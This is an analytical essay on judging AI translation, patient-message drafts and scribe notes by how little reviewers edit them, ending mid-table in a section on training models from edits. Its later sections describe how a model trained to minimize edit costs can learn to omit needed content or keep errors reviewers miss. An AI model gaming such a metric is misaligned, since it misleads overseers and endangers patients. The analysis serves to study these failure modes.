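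It still gives every edit the same weight. Suppose the original sentence is a warning on a medicine leaflet.

| Draft | Text after review | Edits | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients should take this medicine with alcohol | Patients should not take this medicine with alcohol | 1 | 12.5% |
| Patients should not take this medicine with alcohol | People must never combine this drug with alcohol | 5 | 62.5% |
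| Patients should take this medicine with alcohol | Patients should take this medicine with alcohol | 0 | 0% |

The dropped "not" costs one edit, a rewording that nobody needed costs five, and an overlooked error costs none.

Snover and colleagues found that HTER correlated with human judgements of translation quality at least as well as a second person's judgement did. Later work also supports HTER as a rough guide to quality. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) had professional translators post-edit English–Spanish output from several systems. The weakest system's output needed the most editing and led to the worst final texts.

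The pattern was less clear when Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared three systems that translated abstracts of language technology papers from English into French. DeepL produced the best drafts, and post-editors changed them the least, with an HTER of 10.5% against 14.1% for Systran. After post-editing, however, the Systran texts scored 89.7 out of 100 for quality and the DeepL texts scored 84.5. The annotators graded only 24 drafts across all three systems, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

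HTER differed more between two groups of post-editors. Four translators and linguists averaged 8%, while sixteen researchers in the field, who were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers, had an HTER more than ten points higher. Judged by the translators' and linguists' edits, the same systems would look about twice as good. But in the drafts that both groups edited, the researchers correctly fixed 72% of errors (255 of 353), and the translators and linguists correctly fixed 54% (194 of 358). The researchers left 68 errors untouched, and the translators and linguists left 131.

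Some of the researchers' extra edits weren't useful. The researchers made 99 optional changes to text that was already correct, compared with the translators' 49, and introduced slightly more new errors. They also had the advantage of knowing what their own papers meant. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have been following professional advice to change only what is necessary, or may have lacked the knowledge to spot specialist errors. HTER can't distinguish between these explanations, although the first is good practice and the second leaves errors uncorrected.

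### Fluent errors

Until about 2016, most large translation services used statistical systems, which assembled sentences from fragments of existing translations. Their mistakes were often obvious, such as scrambled word order or words that did not agree grammatically. Neural networks produce much smoother translations, but a sentence that reads naturally can still have the wrong meaning.

Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, examined how the switch from statistical to neural translation affected post-editing. In 2014, 43 Japanese students post-edited a statistical translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada repeated the exercise with 28 students and Google's neural translation of the same passage. The neural draft contained 10 major errors, compared with 31 in the statistical draft. The students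 changed about 15% less text than the earlier group, but they corrected only 68% of the major errors, compared with 78% in 2014. On average, 3.2 major errors remained, down from 6.9.

The final texts therefore improved even though the second group corrected a smaller share of the errors. At the earlier rate, about 2.2 errors per text would have remained, so the lower rate left roughly one extra error in each text.

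A better system can lower the catch rate without any change in reviewers' attention, so the students' lower rate doesn't show that fluency made them less careful. Suppose a draft has 20 easy errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 10 hard ones that they catch 60% of the time, for an overall catch rate of 80%. If a new system eliminates the easy errors, the rate drops to 60%, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Yamada's students also came from different universities, and the neural draft had only ten major errors, so two or three difficult ones would make a large difference to the catch rate.

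Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, offer more direct evidence that fluency affects trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five translations, supposedly from one system, and asked how much they trusted it. The fourth translation was clumsy for one group, fluent but wrong for another, and good for the third. Average trust in the system fell by 1.19 (from 3.50 to 2.31) after the clumsy translation, but by only 0.21 after the fluent but wrong one. The smaller drop was not significantly different from the change among people who saw a good translation. Showing readers a correct human version did not significantly lower their trust in the wrong translation.

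The participants were ordinary readers with no access to the original text, and some may not have noticed that the two versions conflicted. The study also used only one example of each kind of error. It offers a reason why people might trust a fluent draft, but it doesn't measure how many errors professional post-editors miss, since they can compare the draft with the source.

### Post-editing a large language model

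*BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) tested fluency more directly by using two drafts from the same model. GPT-5.0 translated a 594-word British newspaper editorial about the European Union into French twice. One prompt only asked for a translation. The other also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French expressions and no phrasing copied from English. Twelve master's students in translation each post-edited one draft, six per draft, without knowing where it came from. Two experienced translators had already agreed on a list of the errors in each draft.

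The more idiomatic draft had 24 errors, compared with 31 in the plain one. Students made about 21 changes per text to the idiomatic draft and 36 to the plain one, excluding the untouched errors that the study's totals include as "missing edits". But they overlooked 70.8% of the errors in the idiomatic draft and 49.2% of those in the plain one, which works out to 17 and about 15 untouched errors per text. If failed and partial corrections also count as retained errors, the totals are about 20 and 21. On either count, the students' review eliminated most or all of the idiomatic draft's seven-error advantage.

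One error was an omission. The editorial described a war that had horrified "European populations". The plain draft translated this literally, while the idiomatic draft used *opinions publiques*, a natural French phrase that leaves out "European". Three of the six students did not restore the word.

Scourneau and De Faria Pires give several possible explanations. The students may have trusted the smoother text too much, or relaxed because it gave them less to do. A translation may also be harder to check when its sentences don't follow the structure of the original, because the reader can't compare the two phrase by phrase. This last explanation would apply even to a reviewer who distrusted the model completely.

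With only six students in each group, chance differences between the two groups could account for some of the gap. The annotators also sometimes judged the errors in the idiomatic draft to be more serious, so the two sets of errors were not equivalent. Still, the second prompt is very close to what a product team might write if it wanted translators to edit less. Its drafts would probably score better on HTER and on a simple error count, but the finished texts were hardly more accurate.

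In both Yamada's comparison and this one, the share of errors that students left uncorrected was about 44% higher with the more fluent draft. That draft would need about 30% fewer errors to offset the increase. Google's neural translation had 68% fewer major errors than the statistical one, so the final text improved. The idiomatic GPT-5.0 draft had only 23% fewer errors than the plain one, so slightly more errors remained after editing. Greater fluency is therefore harmful only when accuracy does not improve enough to make up for the errors that reviewers stop noticing.

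### Paying translators by edit distance

Some translation agencies use edit distance to set pay, paying more when the translator changes more. According to Slator, a publication that covers the language industry, the usual calculation divides the number of changes by the length of the longer text. Heavy cutting and heavy adding therefore count equally, unlike in HTER. Some translation software also lets project managers see how much each translator changed.

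The translation-software vendor wxrks describes sliding scales that pay 10–20% of the normal word rate for reading and confirming a sentence, and 70–100% for more extensive changes. At a normal rate of €0.10 a word, a translator might earn €0.30 for leaving a 20-word sentence unchanged and €1.70 for reworking it.

This creates two bad incentives. The first is to change text that was already good enough. If pay were strictly proportional to edits, a translator would earn five times as much for the pointless rewording of the medicine warning as for restoring the missing "not". *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from GALA, a trade association for translation and localization companies, calls this a conflict of interest, because post-editors are supposed to leave good text alone.

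The other incentive is to check quickly. A translator who spends 40 seconds comparing each unchanged sentence with the original would earn €27 an hour on the scale above, while one who glances at it for ten seconds would earn €108. The fee is the same whether the sentence was correct or the translator missed an error.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of work. Yamada's second group changed 15% less text than the first, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much effort they said post-editing required. If pay were proportional to edit distance, the students with the better system would have earned 15% less for about the same effort. In a paper for the translation company Welocalize, Marg notes that edit distance does not measure mental effort or time, although such metrics often come up in price negotiations.

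Pay by edit distance does not seem to be the norm. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium in 2024. They described 79 post-editing arrangements with agencies, of which 63 paid by the number of words in the original text and nine by the hour. The questionnaire did not list edit distance as an option, but only one arrangement fell under "other method". Of the 81 people who named the best way to price post-editing, 59 chose an hourly rate. Only 21% were satisfied with their income from post-editing for agencies. When Smartcat, another software vendor, asked users how they would prefer to pay for editing and proofreading, one of 54 chose edit distance.

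Translators paid a flat rate per word earn nothing extra for making corrections, which can discourage necessary edits and lower the edit rate. Edit-based pay can raise it by encouraging unnecessary changes. If an agency compares the HTER of two translation systems, the difference could therefore come from how the translators were paid. Hourly pay avoids both problems, but GALA points out that companies would have to decide whether pauses and research count as editing time, and that tracking translators so closely may be intrusive.

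These arguments are based on incentives. The guidelines and surveys document how agencies pay and what translators think of it, but they don't measure how often translators pad their edits or skip their checks.

### Systems that learn from post-edits

When a translator finishes a sentence, the software can use the original and the approved translation to improve later drafts. Commercial tools were doing this by 2016. In *Rethinking Payments*, a column for the American Translators Association that year, Jost Zetzsche described a tool called Lilt that updated its translation engine after every finished segment, usually a sentence, and revised its suggestion with every word the translator typed.

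An adaptive system can learn by adjusting the model's weights, or it can store approved translations and look up similar ones for each new sentence. With a large language model, developers can put the retrieved examples into the prompt without changing the weights. Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, tried this for translation into 14 languages, with a memory of only 358 sentences from asylum reception. Similar examples consistently helped more than random examples or none, especially in languages with little training data. ModernMT, an adaptive neural system, still did best overall, though Google's Gemini Pro beat it in six languages.

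Learning of this kind suits terminology, which accounted for 46% of the errors in DeepL's drafts in the study by Minder and colleagues. A translator who corrects a technical term once should not have to correct it in every later document. But the memory also stores errors the translator missed. If the medicine warning goes through without its "not", the system keeps the faulty sentence as an approved translation and may retrieve it for the next leaflet. Under the instructions in *LangMark*, translators are to review close matches from the memory as well as new machine translations, which gives them another chance to find the error.

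The memory will also absorb one translator's preferences. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a method that could help separate such preferences from errors. Before an experiment on highlighting likely mistakes, they had three professionals edit the same drafts independently. They marked a passage as a minor problem if two of the three had changed it and a major one if all three had. Training only on changes that several translators agreed on would filter out much individual taste, but it would triple the cost of editing and still miss any error that all three translators missed.

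Training translation systems on users' reactions has had mixed results. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) used feedback from the shopping site eBay. Users' five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to produce significant improvements. Indirect feedback from people searching for products across languages worked better, and it reflected whether a translation had helped with a task.

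Kreutzer and colleagues used ratings and searches instead of corrections as the training signal, and Moerman and colleagues compared the quality of the systems' own output. Neither study measured whether adaptation leaves more or fewer errors in post-edited texts.

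## Hospital drafts: patient messages and visit notes judged by how little clinicians change

Hospitals introduced AI drafts largely to save clinicians time, so they track how much of each draft clinicians keep. Two common kinds of draft are replies to messages patients send through online portals and visit notes that an "AI scribe" writes from a recording of the conversation.

### Starting from a draft and keeping it

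*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the drafting tool at UW Health in Wisconsin, which runs inside the electronic health record. When a patient's message arrives, the software sorts it into one of four types (general questions, test results, medications or paperwork). It then sends OpenAI's GPT-4 a prompt for that type, along with the message, the latest clinical note and details such as allergies and current medicines. The doctor can edit the resulting draft or start from a blank reply.

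Hospitals usually report how often clinicians start from a draft, but a clinician who does may still delete most of it. In the New York study by Mandal and colleagues, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 75 professionals started from a draft 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024. At the University Medical Center in Groningen, the Netherlands, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found that 100 physicians started 58% of 919 replies from a draft. In more than half of those replies, less than a tenth of the wording matched the draft, so the drafts contributed much to only about a quarter of all replies.

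The main argument for counting edits is that a draft that needs little work saves typing. Physicians in Groningen who kept at least a tenth of the AI draft's wording spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank reply. But physicians who started from a draft and discarded nearly all of it spent 100 seconds, so a bad draft wastes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) similarly warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

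However, physicians who kept some of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to begin their reply, compared with 34 for those who started from a blank one, presumably because they were reading the draft. Total time was almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. The extra 19 seconds also give physicians a chance to notice mistakes. Once a draft needs little typing, any further time savings must come mostly from reading, and physicians who read faster may miss more mistakes.

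In New York, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for those written from scratch. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so some of the difference may come from using drafts for easier messages. Even if the drafts caused all of it, saving 24 seconds on a fifth of replies averages less than five seconds across all replies. That saving would disappear if clinicians spent six seconds looking at each draft they didn't use. The system also drafted answers to every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved.

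Drafts may help clinicians even when they don't save time. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, summarize 23 studies of drafted replies. In one, by Garcia and colleagues, clinicians used 20% of the drafts and spent as long as before on reading and writing, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. A hospital can therefore have good reasons to want clinicians to use more drafts.

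### Revising the prompt

After the New York hospital refined its prompts, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%, with the largest increase among physicians. The drafts that clinicians chose tended to be shorter, more readable and more informative. Physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral text, while support staff tended to prefer a warmer tone. More informative drafts are better for patients, but a shorter or warmer draft can be just as wrong as the one it replaces. The increase in use does not show which of these changes caused it, and some of it may have come from clinicians getting used to the tool.

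Some revisions clearly aim at substance. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how UCHealth in Colorado changed its prompts in response to users' comments. One change gave the model the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note. When a patient asked about "knuckle swallow" in the morning, the model used the diagnosis in that note to infer that the patient meant swelling from rheumatoid arthritis. But the model had no information about which kind of clinic it was writing for. When another patient reported a watery discharge from one nostril, the draft raised the possibility of leaking spinal fluid. English and colleagues thought this might suit a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant in the clinic that received the message.

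Clinicians at UCHealth used 12% of the drafts. In a survey, 8 of 12 nurses but only 12 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed that the tool carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information. The nurses were also much more likely to recommend it. Nurses may have seen simpler messages, for which the drafts were safer, or they may have been less able to spot clinical mistakes. Either way, a hospital could raise its figures by sending more drafts to nurses.

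This is roughly what happened at UW Health. For the first four months, 27 physicians received drafts generated with a prompt that the hospital's informatics staff had written. Engineers then generated 20 paraphrases of an expert's prompt and kept the five with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They added example answers and chose the version whose test replies most resembled experts' reference answers, with an average similarity score of 99.1, close to the maximum. Results in the clinic varied by measure.

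| Measure at UW Health | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts used | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| Drafts sent unchanged | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Drafts sent unchanged or nearly unchanged | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Drafts given a "thumbs down" | 12.0% | 8.2% |

Physicians complained less about the new drafts but also used fewer of them, and the drop in use was statistically significant after Afshar and colleagues adjusted for differences between physicians. A team's choice between the old and new prompts would therefore have depended on whether it tracked complaints or use. After the study period, the hospital gave 17 nurses access and provided more training, which raised use to 35.8% with the revised prompt still in place, a much larger change than the new wording had produced.

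Yan, Knapp and Leong had more success revising prompts at Sutter Health, a health system in California. After three rounds of revision, physicians accepted 84% of drafts for a separate set of 200 messages, up from 62%. Patients also rated the tone and overall quality more favourably than those of the original drafts. This is better evidence than a rise in use, because physicians judged every draft instead of only the ones they chose, and patients rated the drafts too. But according to Hu and colleagues, a draft counted as accepted if the physician would send it after editing, so the 84% includes drafts with faults, and a patient's approval of a reply doesn't show that its advice is correct.

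*Poetic or Prosaic?* covers 30 primary care physicians at another large academic health system, who used 11% of the 21,073 drafts they saw. As the hospital refined its prompts, physicians kept more of the text in the drafts they used, but they used drafts less often over time. Retention can rise simply because physicians become pickier about which drafts they use. Suppose they keep 80% of the words in good drafts and 40% in mediocre ones, and use equal numbers of each. If they stop using the mediocre drafts, average retention rises from 60% to 80%, even though the model's drafts are no better.

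The same work provides some support for measuring edits. Physicians rated messages for effectiveness, potential misunderstanding and harm without knowing how they had been written, and these ratings correlated strongly with a score for similarity in meaning. Drafts that are close to the final message therefore probably tend to be better. This correlation is to be expected before anyone optimizes for the measure, and the ratings share a weakness with edits because physicians may overlook the same error when rating and when editing.

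Hospitals can also revise prompts without relying on edits. In Groningen, the team tested each version on at least 20 old messages per category, and clinicians commented on whether the answers were correct, harmful or useful. Six other physicians then tried the final version in a dummy system for three months before the hospital locked the prompts and let colleagues use them.

### Twenty physicians and four dangerous drafts

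Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians catch mistakes in AI drafts, which studies of use leave out. In the experiment, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 fictitious patient messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

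At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis, so the other 15 would have let a parent believe it was a stomach bug. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors in the four drafts, and just one corrected all of them.

For each erroneous draft, between 35% and 45% of physicians (seven to nine out of 20) sent it without edits. At least four others changed something and still missed the error. A hospital that counted unedited messages as successes would have included the seven to nine. If it instead assumed that any edit to a bad draft was a correction, it would have overestimated how often physicians caught the errors.

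The figures allow a rough estimate of how likely an unedited message is to contain a significant error. It again assumes that physicians make stylistic edits independently of whether they catch errors. If they catch a third of errors and leave 40% of erroneous drafts untouched, they must make no stylistic edits to 60% of drafts, because 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4. They would then leave 60% of the correct drafts untouched. Of the 18 drafts, each physician would send about 1.6 erroneous and 8.4 correct ones unedited. About 16% of the unedited messages would contain a significant error, compared with 22% of all the drafts, so the lack of edits is only weak evidence of quality.

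The hospital would not have learned of the problem from physicians' opinions of the tool either. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports the physicians' answers to a survey taken after the exercise.

| Physicians agreed that the drafts were or did the following | Share |
|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% |
| Trustworthy | 90% |
| Reduced cognitive workload | 80% |
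| Safe to use | 75% |
| Empathetic | 75% |
| Accurate | 70% |

Most of the people who called the drafts safe had just sent dangerous advice to a fictional patient. A survey and an edit log both depend on physicians noticing what is wrong, so they are not fully independent checks.

Biro and colleagues suggest that attention lapsed because most drafts were fine. If so, physicians might miss a larger share of errors in a better system, where mistakes are rarer. Hu and colleagues' review includes a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. That is well below the 22% of drafts with errors in the simulation.

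Other differences from real work could make the simulation too pessimistic. The physicians didn't know these patients, and nobody would come to harm if they were careless. All of them worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Physicians may have missed the vaccination error more because they hadn't kept up with the guidance than because of how they read the draft. With 20 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain. A hospital could measure its own catch rate by routinely planting errors in drafts. Without a measurement like this, it has little basis for assuming that its clinicians catch most errors.

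### Visit notes at UC Davis

Doctors who review an AI scribe's draft were present at the visit, which should make errors easier to recognize, but the draft is longer than a portal message, so they have more text to check. Physicians in the Davis pilot used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues collected the vendor's editing figures and also asked the physicians about errors.

Each physician was asked to rate ten drafts on each of two days. They reported whether each draft included something by accident, omitted something, invented something or showed bias, then rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but most physicians rated fewer drafts than requested, for a total of 356.

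Physicians had no concerns about 68% of these drafts. In 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%), they found at least one error of severity 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm. One draft falsely stated that a patient had diabetes. Another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. A third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious before review.

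Physicians presumably corrected the errors they reported, but it is unknown what happened to the other 7,189 drafts, which nobody rated. The vendor's figures don't show this, partly because they cover only 960 notes. The amount of editing also doesn't show whether a dangerous error was fixed. A physician can fix one by changing a single word, as with the "not" missing from the medicine leaflet, or change the median 9% of words and miss it. The ratings and editing figures were not linked note by note, so it is also unknown whether physicians edited drafts with serious errors more than others.

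A comparison between specialties suggests that editing can be a poor guide to errors.

| Specialty at UC Davis | Physicians | Drafts rated | Median quality score out of 4 (range) | Notes with editing data | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 12 | 182 | 4.0 (1.8–4.0) | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 11 | 115 | 4.0 (1.4–4.0) | 364 | 9.5% |
| Otolaryngology | 3 | 26 | 4.0 (4.0–4.0) | 21 | 34.4% |
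| Pediatrics | 2 | 18 | 3.8 (3.0–4.0) | 4 | 22.4% |

Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat doctors) gave every draft a perfect score, yet they changed about four times as much text as family doctors, so their drafts would rank as the worst in the hospital if judged by edits. The family doctors and internists edited far less, although some of the drafts they rated were seriously flawed. The numbers are very small, though. The three otolaryngologists may have been generous raters and fussy editors, and the 21 notes with editing data may not be among the 26 they rated.

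The drafts may also have been accurate but too long. The survey didn't ask about length or layout. Cutting text has a large effect on the vendor's retention figure because edits are measured against the length of the final note. An otolaryngologist who only deleted a quarter of a 400-word draft would make 100 edits and leave 300 words, which counts as changing 33% of the note.

### Cutting text and the risk of omissions

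Data from another hospital suggest that clinicians cut a lot from AI drafts. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections at the University of California, Irvine. The drafts came from Abridge, a leading scribe company. Clinicians mostly condensed and restructured the text, and the final versions contained 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer medical terms. The researchers had expected clinicians to replace patients' everyday words with medical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", but this accounted for only about 1% of the everyday terms removed.

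This is compatible with the earlier finding that clinicians change clinical facts more often than style, because deleting a sentence usually removes facts too. It also suggests that a vendor could easily reduce edits by making notes shorter. Doctors would probably welcome shorter notes, which are also easier to check. But an edit log captures unnecessary text more reliably than missing text, because a physician can see an unnecessary sentence and delete it, but has to notice that a sentence is missing before typing it in.

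Suppose a draft could include a ten-word sentence about home safety, which the note needs with probability *q*. If the model includes the sentence, the physician deletes it whenever it isn't needed, so the expected edit cost is 10(1 − *q*). If the model leaves it out, the physician adds it only when it is needed and they notice the gap, which happens with probability *d*. The expected cost is then 10*qd*. Leaving the sentence out is cheaper whenever

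*q* < 1 / (1 + *d*)

If physicians notice every omission, a model that minimizes edits should leave out sentences that fewer than half of notes need, which is reasonable. If they notice only a fifth of omissions, the threshold rises to 83%, and the model would drop a sentence that four out of five notes need. Omissions were already the most common fault at Davis, and physicians there rated some of them as severe, including one where the draft didn't mention a CT scan the doctor had discussed. This is a reason to count omissions separately before treating a fall in edits as an improvement, though it doesn't prove that any scribe has become worse at including important details.

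Of the 207 clinicians at Irvine with enough notes to classify, four made no change to the number of everyday or medical terms in any section. They may have edited other words or signed the scribe's draft unchanged. Another 28 edited very heavily, removing an average of more than 130 everyday terms per section. The three groups did not differ significantly between specialties, which is a reason to suspect that the otolaryngology result at Davis reflects three people's habits more than their field.

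Taylor and colleagues propose tracking both ends of this range over time. A rise in heavily edited notes may mean the scribe has become worse, and a rise in untouched notes may mean physicians have stopped checking. This seems a sensible use of the metric, since a change in either direction prompts a review of the notes and fewer edits don't automatically count as progress.

### What scribe companies do with edits

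Companies want to learn from edits because clinicians rarely volunteer any other feedback. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, submitted through Abridge's app. Over 16 months and 50,123 visits, physicians left written comments on 467, or 0.93%. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never left one, while a single physician left 151. At Davis, by contrast, the hospital asked physicians to rate drafts, and they reported some concern about 32% of them. The hospitals were different and the scribes may have been too, but a gap this large suggests that most problems go unreported when comments are voluntary.

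Of the comments that could bear on safety, 18.5% concerned medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and poor instructions for tapering off a drug. Dai and colleagues caution that a lack of comments doesn't mean a lack of safety concerns, because physicians may correct an error without reporting it. An edit log would capture those corrections and cover every clinician, not just the 55 who wrote comments, so edits are attractive even to a company that cares only about safety.

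Abridge says it uses clinicians' edits. Its white paper, *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* (Oberst, Liang and Lipton), calls edits "a rich signal for modeling purposes" and describes metrics of how much editing notes require. The phrase suggests that edits help develop the models, but the white paper does not explain whether Abridge trains its note-writing model on the edited versions, rewards it for needing fewer changes or uses edits in some other way. The difference matters because a model that imitates final notes learns from what clinicians wrote, while a penalty on edits can reward anything that leads clinicians to change less.

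The white paper also describes checks that don't depend on edits in ordinary use. Before a release, licensed clinicians compare notes from the old and new systems without knowing which is which. The company then gives the new version to a small group of early users trained to edit especially carefully and report problems in detail. A low edit rate in this group is more reassuring than the same rate among ordinary users, who don't have this training, because careful reviewers leave fewer errors uncorrected.

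Clinicians can also highlight a sentence in the draft to see the part of the transcript it came from. This should help them catch invented or distorted statements, but it is less useful for omissions, because omitted information has no sentence in the draft to highlight.

In a later account of its evaluations, Abridge describes edits as implicit feedback on live systems, alongside star ratings and reports of specific errors. It breaks comments and edits into small units and sorts them into more than 50 categories of error. This is a clear improvement on a retention percentage because it distinguishes a corrected dose from a deleted adjective. Abridge also uses other AI models to grade thousands of notes a day, and checks these graders against expert clinicians. The graders could find errors that the signing physician missed, which an analysis of edits cannot do.

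Companies also use reduced editing to sell scribes. Abridge promises clinicians "fewer mechanical edits, more intentional direction". Dean Dalili, the chief medical officer of its competitor DeepScribe, told Fox in *Customizing AI scribes is key to reducing clinician editing time* that a scribe saves little work if doctors still have to rearrange each note to suit their habits. DeepScribe therefore offers more than 50 ways to customize a note. For example, a geriatrician might refer to a patient as "Mr." or "Miss", while a pediatrician uses a first name.

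This is a fair argument, and a setting that a doctor chooses is probably a safer way to remove stylistic edits than a model that learns to minimize all edits. But with such a setting, the number of edits measures how well the scribe fits the doctor's habits, so a hospital shouldn't read a fall in that number as a gain in accuracy. Dalili also said that training on DeepScribe's large collection of users' notes reduces the time doctors spend on edits. He did not say whether these were drafts, signed notes or pairs of the two. If they were signed notes, the model would learn from clinicians' corrections, even without a record of the changes, and also from the errors they left in.

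Hospitals that draft replies with a general-purpose model may have no such training loop. At UW Health, the terms of the system bar OpenAI from using patients' information to train models, so the hospital could adapt the drafts only through the prompt. Everyone also had to share one prompt, which Afshar and colleagues considered a limitation because specialties write differently. Training on each clinician's edits would remove that limitation, but it would also give the model many more chances to learn which errors that clinician tends to miss.

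## How models are trained on edits, and what happens to an error nobody catches

When a nurse sends an AI-drafted reply, the software can store the material the model worked from, the draft it wrote and the text she sent. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) call these the context *x*, the draft *y* and the edited version *y*′. If the nurse changes nothing, *y*′ is the same as *y*. A developer can use this record as a text to imitate, as a comparison between two texts, or as a penalty based on the size of the change. Researchers usually study these kinds of feedback separately, but Misra and colleagues compare them on the same data.

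### The formulas

π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training writes *y* when given *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the original model, which wrote the drafts in the log.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the final texts more likely:

maximize the average of log π(*y*′ | *x*)

This works well if reviewers turn drafts into good texts. But a busy reviewer may improve a draft only a little, and the model would then imitate a mediocre text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the weaker assumption that the edited version is better than the draft:

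maximize the average of log σ(β*r*′ − β*r*)

where *r*′ = log [π(*y*′ | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*′ | *x*)] and *r* = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

*r* measures how much training has raised or lowered the draft's probability, and *r*′ does the same for the edited version. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the score rises when training makes *y*′ more probable relative to *y*. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original model.

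Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the edit cost directly:

minimize the average of *c*(*x*, *y*) + β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

The expected cost *c*(*x*, *y*) is the average amount reviewers would change in this draft, and the other term penalizes departures from the original model. During this training the model writes new drafts that no reviewer has edited, so the developer first trains a second model to predict edit costs from the log. For their theoretical analysis, Misra and colleagues use a pessimistic prediction, the highest cost given by any model that fits the log about equally well. This discourages drafts whose cost seems low only because the prediction is poor, but not drafts whose cost really is low because reviewers miss their errors.

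Cursor's live training of Tab is a relative of the RL method, with a reward for acceptance in place of a penalty for edits.

### One missed dose

Suppose a patient asks how to take a new medicine, and the right answer is one tablet twice a day. The draft reads, "Take two tablets twice a day. Please do not hesitate to reach out with any questions." The nurse shortens the second sentence to "Call us with any questions" and doesn't notice that the dose is wrong.

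SFT treats every word the nurse sent as the right answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so log π(*y*′ | *x*) is a sum with one term for each token. The wrong "two" therefore counts as much as the improved "Call us", and training on this record makes "two tablets" more likely the next time someone asks a similar question. The same happens if the nurse sends the draft unedited.

Over many records, SFT teaches the model to make each error as often as it appears in the final texts. If 10% of drafts have a wrong dose and reviewers catch 60% of these, 4% of the final texts are wrong, and a model that imitates them perfectly will be wrong 4% of the time. A second round with the same catch rate would bring this down to 1.6%. A type of error that nobody catches stays at its original rate.

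Training on edits changes which errors remain. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an obvious error that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 5% contain a hidden error that they never catch. After one round of training in which the model learns to imitate the edited messages perfectly, the obvious error appears in 0.5% of drafts and the hidden one still appears in 5%. The share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 5.5%, but the share of sent messages with an error falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. As with better translation systems, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors (about 8%, down from 45%) because most of the obvious errors are gone.

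In DPO, the score depends on the difference between *r*′ and *r*. The draft and the edited version are identical up to the end of the dose, so the terms for those tokens cancel, and nothing in the comparison directly penalizes "two". If the nurse sends the draft untouched, *r*′ and *r* are equal whatever the model's weights are. The score is then log σ(0), or −0.69, so unedited drafts have no effect on training, even when they are correct.

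The cancellation is only approximate when the edit comes before the dose, for example in the greeting, because the model then calculates the probability of "two" after different words in each version. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds that when two texts differ in a single token in the middle, one DPO step will probably lower the probability of both, and more so when they share a long ending. This could make the wrong dose less likely, but it could also make a correct dose in the same position less likely.

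The untouched draft has an edit cost of zero, the best possible score. In the edited draft, all of the edit cost comes from the second sentence, so training will improve that closing line and leave the dose unchanged.

| Method | Nurse misses the dose and edits another sentence | Nurse sends the draft untouched | Nurse corrects the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Makes the wrong dose more likely | Makes the wrong dose more likely | Makes the right dose more likely |
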